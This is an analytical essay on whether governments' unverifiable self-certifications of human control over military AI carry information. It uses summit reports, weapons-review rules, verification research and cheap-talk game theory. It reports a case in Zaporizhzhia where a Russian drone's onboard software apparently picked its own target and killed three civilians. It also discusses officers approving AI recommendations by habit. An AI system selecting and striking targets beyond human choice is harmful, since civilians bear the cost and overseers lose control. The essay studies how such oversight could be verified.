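# Cheap talk and the information value of unverifiable military AI certifications

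## What a state claims when it certifies its own military AI oversight

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out objects in drone footage, sift intelligence and assess threats, and some weapons can select and strike a target with no further human action. Governments that field such systems publicly describe how they keep them under human and legal control. Other governments must decide how much to believe, usually with no way to check. A prominent recent example came out of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

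The public learned of the agreement a day later, when Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) He added that SI should not be autonomous for major military actions. He later said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both wordings appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and they do not describe quite the same agreement. The first covers even a drone picking one truck out of a column, while under the later one machines could make many decisions without humans once a major operation is under way.

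The Chinese account is more guarded. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article does not mention military uses of AI. It also attributes no remark about AI to Trump, so its readers would learn what Xi recommended but not of any agreement on AI between the two men.

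VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint "peace declaration" in Shenzhen on the same day. As described in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), it covered subjects including nuclear risk, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, but not AI, and Putin told reporters that nobody would have to comply with it. Yet only two months earlier, after the leaders' September summit, the White House had published a fact sheet announcing a regular US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

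The Shenzhen understanding had a precedent in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, compares the two. The 2024 statement was much narrower, covering a single decision that hardly needs a definition. It was also better documented, since Washington and Beijing each included it in their written summaries of the meeting. Bessent's version is far broader and far less precise. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could satisfy it by approving an operation as a whole or would have to confirm each strike, and neither government has answered. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither has explained how the arrangement would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance.

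Bessent reported what two leaders think should happen, but he did not report either of them as claiming that his own forces already work that way. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore a declaration, in the broad sense of a public statement about military AI, but not a certification. A certification is a government's formal statement that its own military AI meets a stated standard of oversight, where oversight means the rules, people, tests and reviews by which a state keeps its military AI under human and legal control. Unlike the view that humans should decide, a certification is a factual claim about a state's own forces and can be false.

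### What a fuller certification would assert

A substantive certification would include claims about who authorises the use of force, how the military tests its systems, what its lawyers have concluded, and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

Human authorisation is the only one of the four that came up in Shenzhen. If a state certifies that an officer approves every strike, the claim could be true and still mean very little. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* describes how an AI system can gather the intelligence, recommend the target, pick the time of attack, and then request an officer's consent. If the officer has a few seconds and no independent information, consent becomes a formality. Automation bias makes this worse, because people tend to trust a technical system's recommendation even when it is inaccurate. A useful certification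 would therefore also have to state which decisions need approval, how long the officer has, what the officer can see besides the machine's recommendation, and whether the officer can refuse it or call off the attack.

Claims about testing concern what a system did in trials and whether the trials resembled the conditions of war. They also need a date, because a software update may change the behaviour that the testers measured. A legal claim asserts that the state's lawyers have examined the system and found that its forces can use it lawfully. Under the law of armed conflict, those forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage, and take precautions before an attack. Accountability means that an identifiable person answers for a bad outcome, and that the records allow an investigator to work out what happened. The UN Institute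 for Disarmament Research ran a tabletop exercise at each of five regional consultations in 2025, and Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that the exercises reinforced the importance of design choices, user interfaces, procurement guidelines and documentation for accountability in practice.

A state certifies its systems against a stated standard, and states do not share one. The same consultations found no single pathway to responsible governance of military AI, which Afina attributes to differences in security environment, legal tradition, threat perception and technological maturity. Two governments could both certify their systems truthfully and mean quite different levels of control. A rival told that a system "meets the standard" should first ask which standard it meets and who wrote it.

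Governments already make claims that resemble parts of a certification, and three existing forms show what such claims look like.

The oldest of these claims is that the state has conducted a weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts the review itself, by whatever procedure it chooses. The Protocol does not provide for an outside reviewer or require the state to publish the result. China and Russia are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, though the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. AI fits this scheme somewhat awkwardly. A missile is plainly a weapon, but lawyers can disagree about whether software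 that only recommends targets to an officer is a "means of warfare". An update may also change software after its review, whereas a missile usually stays the same.

Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is an internal rule that the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and replaced with a revised text in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and the directive does not require a human to approve each strike, though many people read it that way. Developers must test their systems under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the forces field them. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including some human-supervised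 systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for urgent military need. A foreign government can read the directive online but not the reviews, so it does not know how faithfully the Pentagon applies the rule.

The closest thing to a certification between states is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. States that endorse it commit to measures including legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training for personnel, rigorous testing, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The February text also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that passage from the November text, but Biden and Xi agreed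 on much the same thing a year later. The Declaration has no legal force and no inspectors. By late November 2024, the State Department listed 58 endorsing states. China and Russia, the governments Washington would most like to hear from, were not among them.

Diplomats in Geneva have been trying for over a decade to agree on something firmer. On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reported that the conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Before the conference, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument and 76 ready to negotiate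 from the existing draft.

### Why some governments prefer to certify themselves

With that much support for binding rules, why would a government prefer to vouch for itself?

One reason is military competition. States fear that strict limits on their own systems will let rivals respond faster, as Sky News Arabia notes. A government that writes its own standard can choose one that interferes least with its plans, and can change it later without anyone's approval. Bessent stressed that the Shenzhen understanding would not affect the contest for AI supremacy. He would probably find it harder to give that assurance about an agreement that included inspectors.

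Sovereignty is another obstacle to outside inspection. Trump has declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted by VOA, and a foreign inspection team on an American base would clearly fit that description. Other governments are also reluctant. Of the 26 countries most active at the March 2026 session of the Geneva experts' group, Automated Decision Research counted eight that do not support a binding instrument and five with no declared position.

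Secrecy matters too, because an inspector who learned enough to confirm a weapon's oversight would probably learn something about how to defeat the weapon. In practice, an inspector also needs an agreed standard to inspect against. The Geneva experts have only just received their two years to develop an instrument, while a national standard is available now.

A rule can be binding without letting outsiders check compliance, so the 130 states do not necessarily support inspection. Article 36 is binding law, yet each party assesses its own compliance. A treaty on autonomous weapons could work the same way. Governments would then have a legal obligation to comply, but each would still certify its own conduct to the others without outside inspection.

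Governments with excellent oversight and governments with poor oversight both have these reasons, because both have secrets and rivals and are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. So when a state offers its word in place of an inspection, a rival cannot conclude from the offer alone that the state has something to hide. The rival has to judge how much the state's assurance reveals about its oversight.

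### A worked example

A small numerical example helps make that question precise. One government, the *sender*, certifies that its military AI is under proper human and legal control. A rival government, the *receiver*, has to decide what to believe. The sender's oversight is either *sound*, meaning as certified, or *lax*, meaning weaker than certified. This is the sender's *type*, which the sender knows and the receiver does not. Real oversight comes in degrees, and a state may control its missiles strictly and its drones loosely, but two types are enough to show the logic.

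Before the sender makes any statement, the receiver thinks the sender is equally likely to be sound or lax, so the starting probability that the sender is sound, called the *prior*, is 0.5. After a certification, the receiver revises this probability, and the result is called the *posterior*.

How far should the revision go? That depends on who certifies. Suppose that every sound state does, since it has a true and flattering claim to make. Some lax states certify as well, falsely. Let *m* be the share of lax states that do so. Now imagine 200 possible senders, 100 of them sound and 100 lax. All 100 sound states certify, and 100 × *m* lax states join them. A receiver who hears a certification knows that it comes from somewhere in this group, so the probability that the sender is sound is

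posterior = 100 / (100 + 100*m*) = 1 / (1 + *m*).

The same result can be written in terms of odds, which is often more convenient. The *likelihood ratio* is the rate at which sound states certify divided by the rate at which lax ones do, here 1/*m*. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds in the example are even, so a likelihood ratio of 5 gives odds of 5 to 1 that the sender is sound, or a probability of about 0.83. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the certification carries no information about type.

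The receiver must also choose whether to stay on guard or relax. Staying on guard might mean extra sensors, crews on alert, and war plans that assume the rival's systems could fire without a human order. Suppose this brings a loss of 1, whatever the sender's type. Relaxing brings no loss if the sender is sound and a loss of 4 if the sender is lax, because sooner or later a poorly supervised system does something the receiver has stopped preparing for. If *p* is the probability that the sender is sound, the expected loss from relaxing is 4 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 1 only when *p* is above 0.75.

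So the receiver relaxes only if 1/(1 + *m*) is greater than 0.75, which requires *m* to be below one third. Put the other way, sound states must be more than three times as likely to certify as lax ones. Here are three values of *m*:

| Share of lax states that certify (*m*) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior that the sender is sound | Expected loss from relaxing | Receiver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
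| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | keeps guard up |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | keeps guard up |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | relaxes |

When *m* is 1, every lax state certifies. The receiver then gets the same message from every state, so its belief stays at 0.5.

When *m* = 0.5, half of the lax states do not certify, so a certification is real evidence and raises the receiver's confidence from one half to two thirds. The receiver still acts as it would have if the sender had stayed quiet, because two thirds is below the level of confidence at which it would act differently. A certification can therefore be informative without giving a rival enough reason to relax.

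At *m* = 0.2 the receiver relaxes when a state certifies. One certifying state in six is lax, but relaxing still lowers the receiver's average loss. Of the 200 imagined senders, 120 certify, and the receiver's expected loss against each of them is 0.67. The other 80 stay silent, and the receiver does not relax against them, losing 1 each time. Its average loss is 0.8, compared with 1 for a receiver that never relaxes, so certification reduces the loss by 0.2. If no lax state certified, the reduction would be 0.5, the most that any certification could achieve for this receiver.

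Because every sound state certifies, a state that stays silent must be lax, and the receiver's belief that it is sound drops to zero. Averaged over all 200 states, the receiver's belief remains 0.5, since 120 certifying states at 0.83 and 80 silent states at zero still amount to the original 100 sound states. Certification can help receivers distinguish more trustworthy states from less trustworthy ones, but it cannot make receivers more confident about all of them at once unless it also leads some states to improve their oversight.

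The assumption that every sound state certifies is generous, because some might stay silent out of secrecy or habit. If only 60 per cent of sound states certify, along with 20 per cent of lax ones, the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 3 and the posterior is exactly 0.75, which leaves the receiver indifferent between the two courses. Silence is also weaker evidence of laxity, since one silent state in three is now sound.

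The threshold of one third depends on the receiver's prior and the stakes, so the same certification can lead one rival to relax but not another. A more suspicious receiver, with a prior of 0.3, would relax only if *m* were below one seventh, while a friendlier one, with a prior of 0.6, would relax if *m* were below one half. A receiver whose prior was already above 0.75 would relax without a certification. Higher stakes also lower the threshold. If the loss from relaxing towards a lax state were 9 instead of 4, the even-handed receiver in the example would need a posterior above 0.89, and *m* would have to be below one eighth.

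The share of lax states that certify, *m*, depends on what a lax government expects to gain if its rival believes the claim, and on what it expects to lose, at home or abroad, if the claim turns out to be false. The wording of a certification does not determine *m*, because a lax state can copy any wording that a sound state can write.

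## Why a rival cannot check the claim, and what withheld evidence shows

A certification is unverifiable when the receiver has no way to check it at the moment the sender makes it. Some claims would remain uncertain even if the sender gave inspectors full access. Inspectors could settle others quickly if the sender let them in. Still others can't be checked now, but later events, such as a weapon failing to explode or a document leaking, may reveal whether they were true. A receiver that doesn't distinguish these cases will misinterpret a state's secrecy.

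### Claims that no inspector could settle

Suppose a state certifies that an officer exercises real judgement over every strike and, improbably, lets its rival's inspectors into the control room. They find a log showing that in one month the machine proposed 400 targets and the officer approved 392 of them, usually within nine seconds. The log would look the same whether the machine was very good and nine seconds was enough to confirm its proposals, or the officer stopped checking them in the first week. The inspectors could get better evidence by slipping in some false targets and counting how many the officer rejects. But an officer who knows that foreigners are watching will be unusually alert, and performance in a calm exercise doesn't reliably predict performance forty hours into a battle.

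More careful wording does not remove the problem. The summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced *Pathways to Action*. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) says that AI decision aids should support human judgement, not replace it, and that the degree of human involvement should suit the circumstances, including the operator's training and fatigue. This is sensible advice, but nobody has an instrument that measures compliance with it.

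Claims about how a system will behave in war are also hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with nuclear weapons, which have been easier to inspect. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads, and any trained expert could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable method for detecting an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens. Researchers are trying to break neural networks into parts that people can understand, but the results are not yet proof that experts would generally accept. An inspector with a complete copy of a rival's targeting software could therefore test it at length and still not know what it would do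 in a battle that nobody had simulated.

### Claims that the state could let others check

Much of a certification concerns more mundane facts that an inspector with access could check: whether the lawyers have a written review on file, whether the testers tested this version of the software or the one before it, and whether the officer's console has a "no" button and anyone ever presses it. *Pathways to Action* asks states to keep audit trails and to consider digital forensics and after-action reviews, so a state that followed it would have the records. But it proposes only that states voluntarily share information about their oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security", and each state decides for itself what is consistent.

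Most technical work on what inspectors could verify about AI, if a state cooperated, concerns data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and espionage. In time, the hardware methods could confirm which model a data centre trained, and with what data and code. For now, Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get round them, because engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools.

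Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are somewhat more hopeful, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras without waiting for chips that report their own location. But they also warn that testing models is an immature science. Even if inspectors were sure they had the right model and a secure place to test it, they might not be able to determine many of its important properties.

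These findings transfer only partly to military oversight. Baker and colleagues' methods are for activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for months. They might one day show that the large model inside a command system is the one that passed its tests. They would not help with a drone that carries one small computer, and they do not address what an officer does with an AI recommendation.

The people-based methods come closer, since a former operator can describe how the approvals were actually made. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. The more cautious view seems right for military AI, since armed forces select for loyalty and can imprison people who talk.

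Access to one system also doesn't reveal what the state has elsewhere. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts how international nuclear inspectors concentrated for years on the facilities governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A state could similarly show every visitor the same exemplary drone unit and keep its other units out of sight.

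### Claims that wreckage may later expose

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that no human had chosen the drone's final target. They had no access to the Russian unit that launched it.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, sets out their reasoning. The drones had cameras but no antennas that would have let an operator steer them. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Inside, investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so they could view the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course and read code that, they said, showed which kinds of object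 the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

These clues are not equally strong. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a missing antenna does not prove that a machine chose the target, because a drone without one could be following a preset route. The code is much better evidence, but outsiders must take it on trust from Ukrainian officials, who are not neutral. The Times reporters saw and photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed part was its own. This confirms what hardware the drones carried, but not what the software did. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the paper that if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

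Whether these findings would have shown a certification to be false depends on its wording. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone towards a specific petrol station. A state that had certified "a human authorises every attack" could say that a human had authorised this one. The claim "a human selects every target" would be harder to defend, since the software apparently picked out the object to hit, perhaps a propane tank, once the drone arrived.

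Wreckage is also limited because it can reveal that a weapon had no link to a human, but not whether the person at the other end of a link was paying attention. A state whose officers approve everything by habit therefore runs much less risk of exposure than one that leaves people out altogether. The investigators were lucky that some of the drones failed to explode and that nobody had encrypted the minicomputer, and a state could easily reduce its risk by encrypting the next one. The possibility of exposure may make a lax government hesitate before it certifies, but it does not help a receiver that has to decide today whether to lower its guard.

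### If showing evidence were free

So a state often holds records that would support its certification, and keeps them to itself. Should its rival assume the worst?

In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately studied a seller who knows the quality of the goods and can prove it to buyers at no cost. The seller may keep quiet but cannot forge the proof. Grossman and Milgrom showed that sellers of mediocre goods cannot hide their quality by saying nothing, because buyers can reason about who would want to stay silent.

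To see how, suppose oversight has four equally likely grades, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), instead of the sound and lax types. Each state wants its rival to assign it the highest possible grade. If no state shows any evidence, the rival assigns every state the average grade, 2.5. A state of grade 4 can do better by opening its files. The silent states are then those of grades 1 to 3, and their average is 2.

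| Grades still silent | Rival's estimate of a silent state | Highest silent grade that gains by showing its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | none |

Each time the states in one grade show their evidence, the rival thinks worse of those that stay silent, so the states in the next grade down show theirs too. In the end every state except the worst has shown its evidence, and the rival correctly infers that a silent state is grade 1. Economists call this unravelling.

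Militaries almost never give rivals their test reports and approval logs. If the argument applied to military AI, a rival could ask for these records and treat any state that declined as lax, so certifications would hardly matter. The rival would then have to give nearly every military power the bottom grade, which is a good reason to suspect that one of the argument's assumptions fails.

Several of these assumptions fail in practice. The receiver must know that the evidence exists, but a state may never have measured how often its officers reject a recommendation, and so may have nothing to show. The evidence must also be impossible to fake, but a government could fake approval logs that it compiled itself. The hardware that Baker and colleagues want to build is partly meant to turn such logs into proof. The most serious failure is in the assumption that a state loses nothing by showing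 its evidence.

### Why sound states keep their evidence to themselves

Records detailed enough to convince a rival could also help it defeat the system. Test reports list the conditions in which the system failed, and approval logs show how long an officer takes to respond, and therefore how long an attacker has. Good oversight can itself be a weakness once an enemy knows the details. If a weapon never fires without an officer's consent, a rival can disable it by jamming the link to the officer. A state with sound oversight may therefore have more to lose from opening its records than a state with lax oversight.

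The unravelling can stop early if disclosure itself leaves a state worse off. If showing evidence leaves a state worse off by 1.2, on the same scale as the grades, a state of grade 4 still shows its files, because it ends up with 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 rather than the 2.5 it would get by staying silent. The remaining silent states then average 2.0. A state of grade 3 would end up with only 1.8 if it showed its files, so it stays silent. The rival therefore cannot tell whether a silent state is good, poor or terrible.

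The outcome also depends on what the rival expects. If it had expected grade 3 states to disclose as well, it would have estimated a silent state's grade at 1.5, and a grade 3 state would then have preferred the 1.8 it gets from disclosing. Silence can therefore mean different things in different relationships, even when states lose the same amount by disclosing.

If the loss from disclosing rises to 2.2, the best state would end up with 1.8 by disclosing, compared with 2.5 if every state stays silent. States of all four grades therefore withhold their evidence, and the rival's estimate does not change.

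Arms control has a version of this problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states spend so much on weapons when they could agree to spend less and be no worse off. They argue that an agreement needs monitoring that reveals enough to show a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. Often no arrangement does both, so two governments can fail to reach a deal that both want and intend to honour. Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in cases as different as Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and the arms competition between the superpowers. Test reports and approval logs create the same conflict for military AI.

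Baker reads the history more optimistically. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which is among the most sensitive information a state holds. He also finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures. He argues that, with enough preparation, inspecting AI chips need not raise worse secrecy problems than states accepted in the nuclear case.

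That may well be right about chips. But the nuclear successes depended on finding a measurement, like the neutron detector's, that settled the question and revealed little else. A comparable device for oversight would have to confirm that officers reject bad targets without revealing how quickly they do it or what the machine mistakes for a tank. Nobody has built one, so for now withheld files are weak evidence of lax oversight.

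### When a state refuses to certify at all

Secrecy is a good excuse for withholding records but a much worse one for refusing to certify, because a certification is only a statement and need not contain test data or response times. One might therefore expect a refusal to certify to reveal more than a refusal to share records.

In the running example, suppose that all sound states certify and 90 per cent of lax ones do too. A certification then raises the receiver's belief that the state is sound only from 0.5 to 100/190, or about 0.526, while a refusal proves that the state is lax.

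This proof matters most to a receiver that was already inclined to trust the sender. The receiver in the example relaxes only if the probability is above 0.75, so it stays on guard both after a certification (0.526) and after a refusal (zero). A receiver that began at 0.8 would already be relaxed. A certification would raise its belief only to 0.82, but a refusal would put it back on guard.

The proof holds only if no sound state ever refuses. The next table drops that assumption but still has ten in every hundred lax states refusing.

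| Share of sound states that refuse | Probability of soundness after a certification | Probability of soundness after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Refusal no longer proves that a state is unsound if even a few sound states refuse. If five sound states in a hundred refuse, one refuser in three is sound. At ten in a hundred, a refusal carries no information, and above that rate it makes the state more likely to be sound. This last case could happen if a government whose lawyers take commitments seriously declines to sign a text that it cannot honour in every detail, while a careless government signs any text it is given.

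Inferences from refusal therefore depend on how often sound states have other reasons to refuse. The summit in A Coruña gives some idea.

### Who declined in A Coruña, and why

Endorsing *Pathways to Action* is not quite the same as certifying, because the text invites states to do various things but does not require them to claim that they have done them. Still, 85 governments could choose at the same time whether to endorse a public statement about responsible military AI. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reported that only 35 endorsed it on the day, and that the United States and China were not among them. Russia did not attend.

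The count rose from 35 to 40 by late February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, still without the three great powers. A rival that had lowered its opinion of every government missing on 5 February would soon have had to revise that opinion for about ten of them, though ten armed forces are unlikely to have reformed their oversight in the meantime.

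Some governments apparently held back from signing for diplomatic reasons unrelated to how they supervise their drones. Delegates told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries wary of signing joint texts. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure where they stand with the great powers find it hard to sign principles those powers might oppose.

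The American refusal followed a change of government. The United States had endorsed the texts of the earlier summits in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published just before the A Coruña summit, describes how the Trump administration turned against international rules of this kind. In October 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI, objecting to "a global governance regime" and to the loss of sovereignty. Its reasons for that vote may not fully explain why it stayed out in A Coruña, but they would explain a refusal by a state with excellent oversight just as well as one by a state with none.

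Just Security also notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and accepts no limit on the use of AI beyond "any lawful use". A suspicious rival would learn more from that strategy than from the missing signature, because the strategy is about American practice.

China's record is a better warning against reading too much into a refusal. It endorsed the 2023 text but not the 2024 Seoul text, which Just Security attributes mainly to a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Only two months later, Xi agreed with Biden in Lima that humans should control those decisions, so China evidently objected to something other than the principle. From the refusal alone, a rival might have concluded that Beijing wanted to leave such decisions to machines.

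The 2026 text contains no such passage, and China still did not endorse it. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese delegation said at the summit that weapon systems should always remain under human control. The newsletter also relays a Beijing Daily reporter's unofficial account of China's motives. According to that account, Beijing found "responsible use" too vague, suspected that the rules would lock in the lead of countries that had started earlier, and doubted that anyone could verify compliance in such a secretive field.

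The signatures are not much more informative than the refusals. Ukraine endorsed *Pathways to Action*, and Meduza reports that its forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets on their own. The tests do not breach the text, which does not ban such systems, but a rival that inferred from Ukraine's signature that its officers choose every target would be mistaken.

A receiver can learn more by watching whether a state still refuses after its reason for refusing is removed. The nuclear passage explained China's absence in 2024 but cannot explain its absence in 2026. The complaints about vague wording and unfair rules remain, and a sound state could hold them as sincerely as a lax one. If a later text resolved those complaints too and China still declined, an innocent explanation would be less plausible.

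## How much a costless claim can convey

The Chinese delegation said in A Coruña that weapon systems should always remain under human control. This statement was costless and did not bind Beijing, and the other delegations could not check whether Chinese forces complied with it. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) defines them as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, though they may still change what the listener believes.

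In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) formally defines talk as "cheap" when each side's payoff depends on the sender's type and the receiver's action, but not on which message the sender chose. A certification that is cheap in this sense may still have enormous consequences if a rival sends its alert crews home after hearing it.

Cheap talk can be true, unlike a lie, which the speaker knows to be false. A sound state that certifies honestly may be engaging in cheap talk just as much as a lax state that copies its wording.

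A promise is different again, because it concerns what the speaker will do. The listener should ask whether the speaker would still want to do it once the listener believes the promise. A certification describes how things already are. For such claims, Farrell and Rabin suggest asking whether the speaker would want the listener to believe the claim if, and only if, it were true. "Our officers approve every strike" passes this test only if a state whose officers don't approve every strike would prefer its rival to know that.

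With verifiable disclosure, the sender can stay silent but cannot lie, like the sellers in Grossman and Milgrom's argument. Sobel's example is a pianist, who can prove that she plays well by playing, but cannot prove that she plays no better, since she might be holding back. With a costly signal, the sender loses something by sending the message, and a weaker type loses more. These differences matter most when every sender wants the receiver to think as highly of it as possible. Sobel notes that senders then disclose verifiable evidence voluntarily, and costly signals can reveal the truth with some waste, but cheap talk reveals nothing.

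A false certification could embarrass the government later, at home or abroad. The theory leaves out that possible penalty to show what the words can convey on their own.

### Why a rival can always stop listening

If a rival ignores certifications, a state gains nothing by certifying truthfully, so it may as well always certify or decide by coin toss. And if states certify regardless of their type, the rival is right to ignore their certifications. This is an equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Game theorists call it a *babbling* equilibrium, and it exists in every cheap-talk game, even when both sides want exactly the same thing.

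Babbling is always possible, but that does not make it likely. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm deciding whether to give an applicant, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. Suppose she would be bored in the easy job if her ability is high and miserable in the demanding job if it is low. Then she can just tell the firm her ability, and the firm should believe her. The firm could in theory treat "my ability is high" as meaningless noise, but that would be absurd between people who share a language. Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will claim high ability in either case, and the firm will learn nothing. So a rival that dismisses a certification needs to think that a lax state would have wanted to make the same claim, not just that the claim is cheap talk.

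In the running example, only a fifth of lax states certified (*m* = 0.2), and the receiver relaxed on hearing a certification. Suppose now that every state, sound or lax, wants its rival to relax. The 80 lax states that stayed silent face a rival on guard, and they could get it to relax just by issuing a press release. As they start to certify, *m* rises past one third and the receiver stops relaxing.

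An *m* of 0.5 could persist because the receiver stays on guard whether or not it hears a certification, so a lax state gains nothing by issuing one. Cheap talk can therefore change the receiver's belief in this example, but not its behaviour. More generally, according to Sobel, if every type of sender ranks the receiver's possible actions in the same order, the receiver takes the same action whatever it hears.

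### How an exaggerating state can still inform its rival

For cheap talk to affect a rival's behaviour, then, different types of state must want different things from the rival. They need not want to tell the truth. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied senders that all want to exaggerate somewhat, and found that such senders can still convey a rough version of what they know. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum to the article, found mistakes in one of its proofs and repaired them, and the theorem stands.)

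To apply the model to military AI, we replace the sound and lax types with a scale. A state's quality of oversight, *t*, lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The state knows its own *t*. The rival estimates *t* and adjusts its guard accordingly, so it wants the estimate to be as accurate as possible. The state wants the estimate to be *t* + *b*, where the bias *b* is the amount by which it wants the rival to overrate it. Both sides know *b*, and each side's loss is the squared difference between the rival's estimate and the estimate that side prefers.

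A state with poor oversight of its weapons may want its rival to overrate that oversight, but only a little. One possible reason is that a rival convinced that humans control every weapon would mistake an accidental strike for a deliberate attack.

Exact claims cannot be credible here, because a biased state would exaggerate. If the rival believed whatever number it heard, a state with a quality of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would claim 0.6. If the rival learned to subtract 0.1, the state would claim 0.7, and so on. But suppose a state can only certify or stay silent, and certifies when its quality is above some cut-off *x*. The rival's best estimate of a silent state's quality is then *x*/2, the middle of the range from 0 to *x*, and its best estimate for a certifying state is (1 + *x*)/2, the middle of the range from *x* to 1.

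A state exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two estimates. If it preferred the higher one, states slightly below it would certify as well, and the cut-off would move. The estimate it would like is *x* + *b*, so this has to lie halfway between the two on offer:

*x* + *b* = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = *x*/2 + 1/4

Subtracting *x*/2 and *b* from both sides leaves *x*/2 = 1/4 − *b*, so

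*x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

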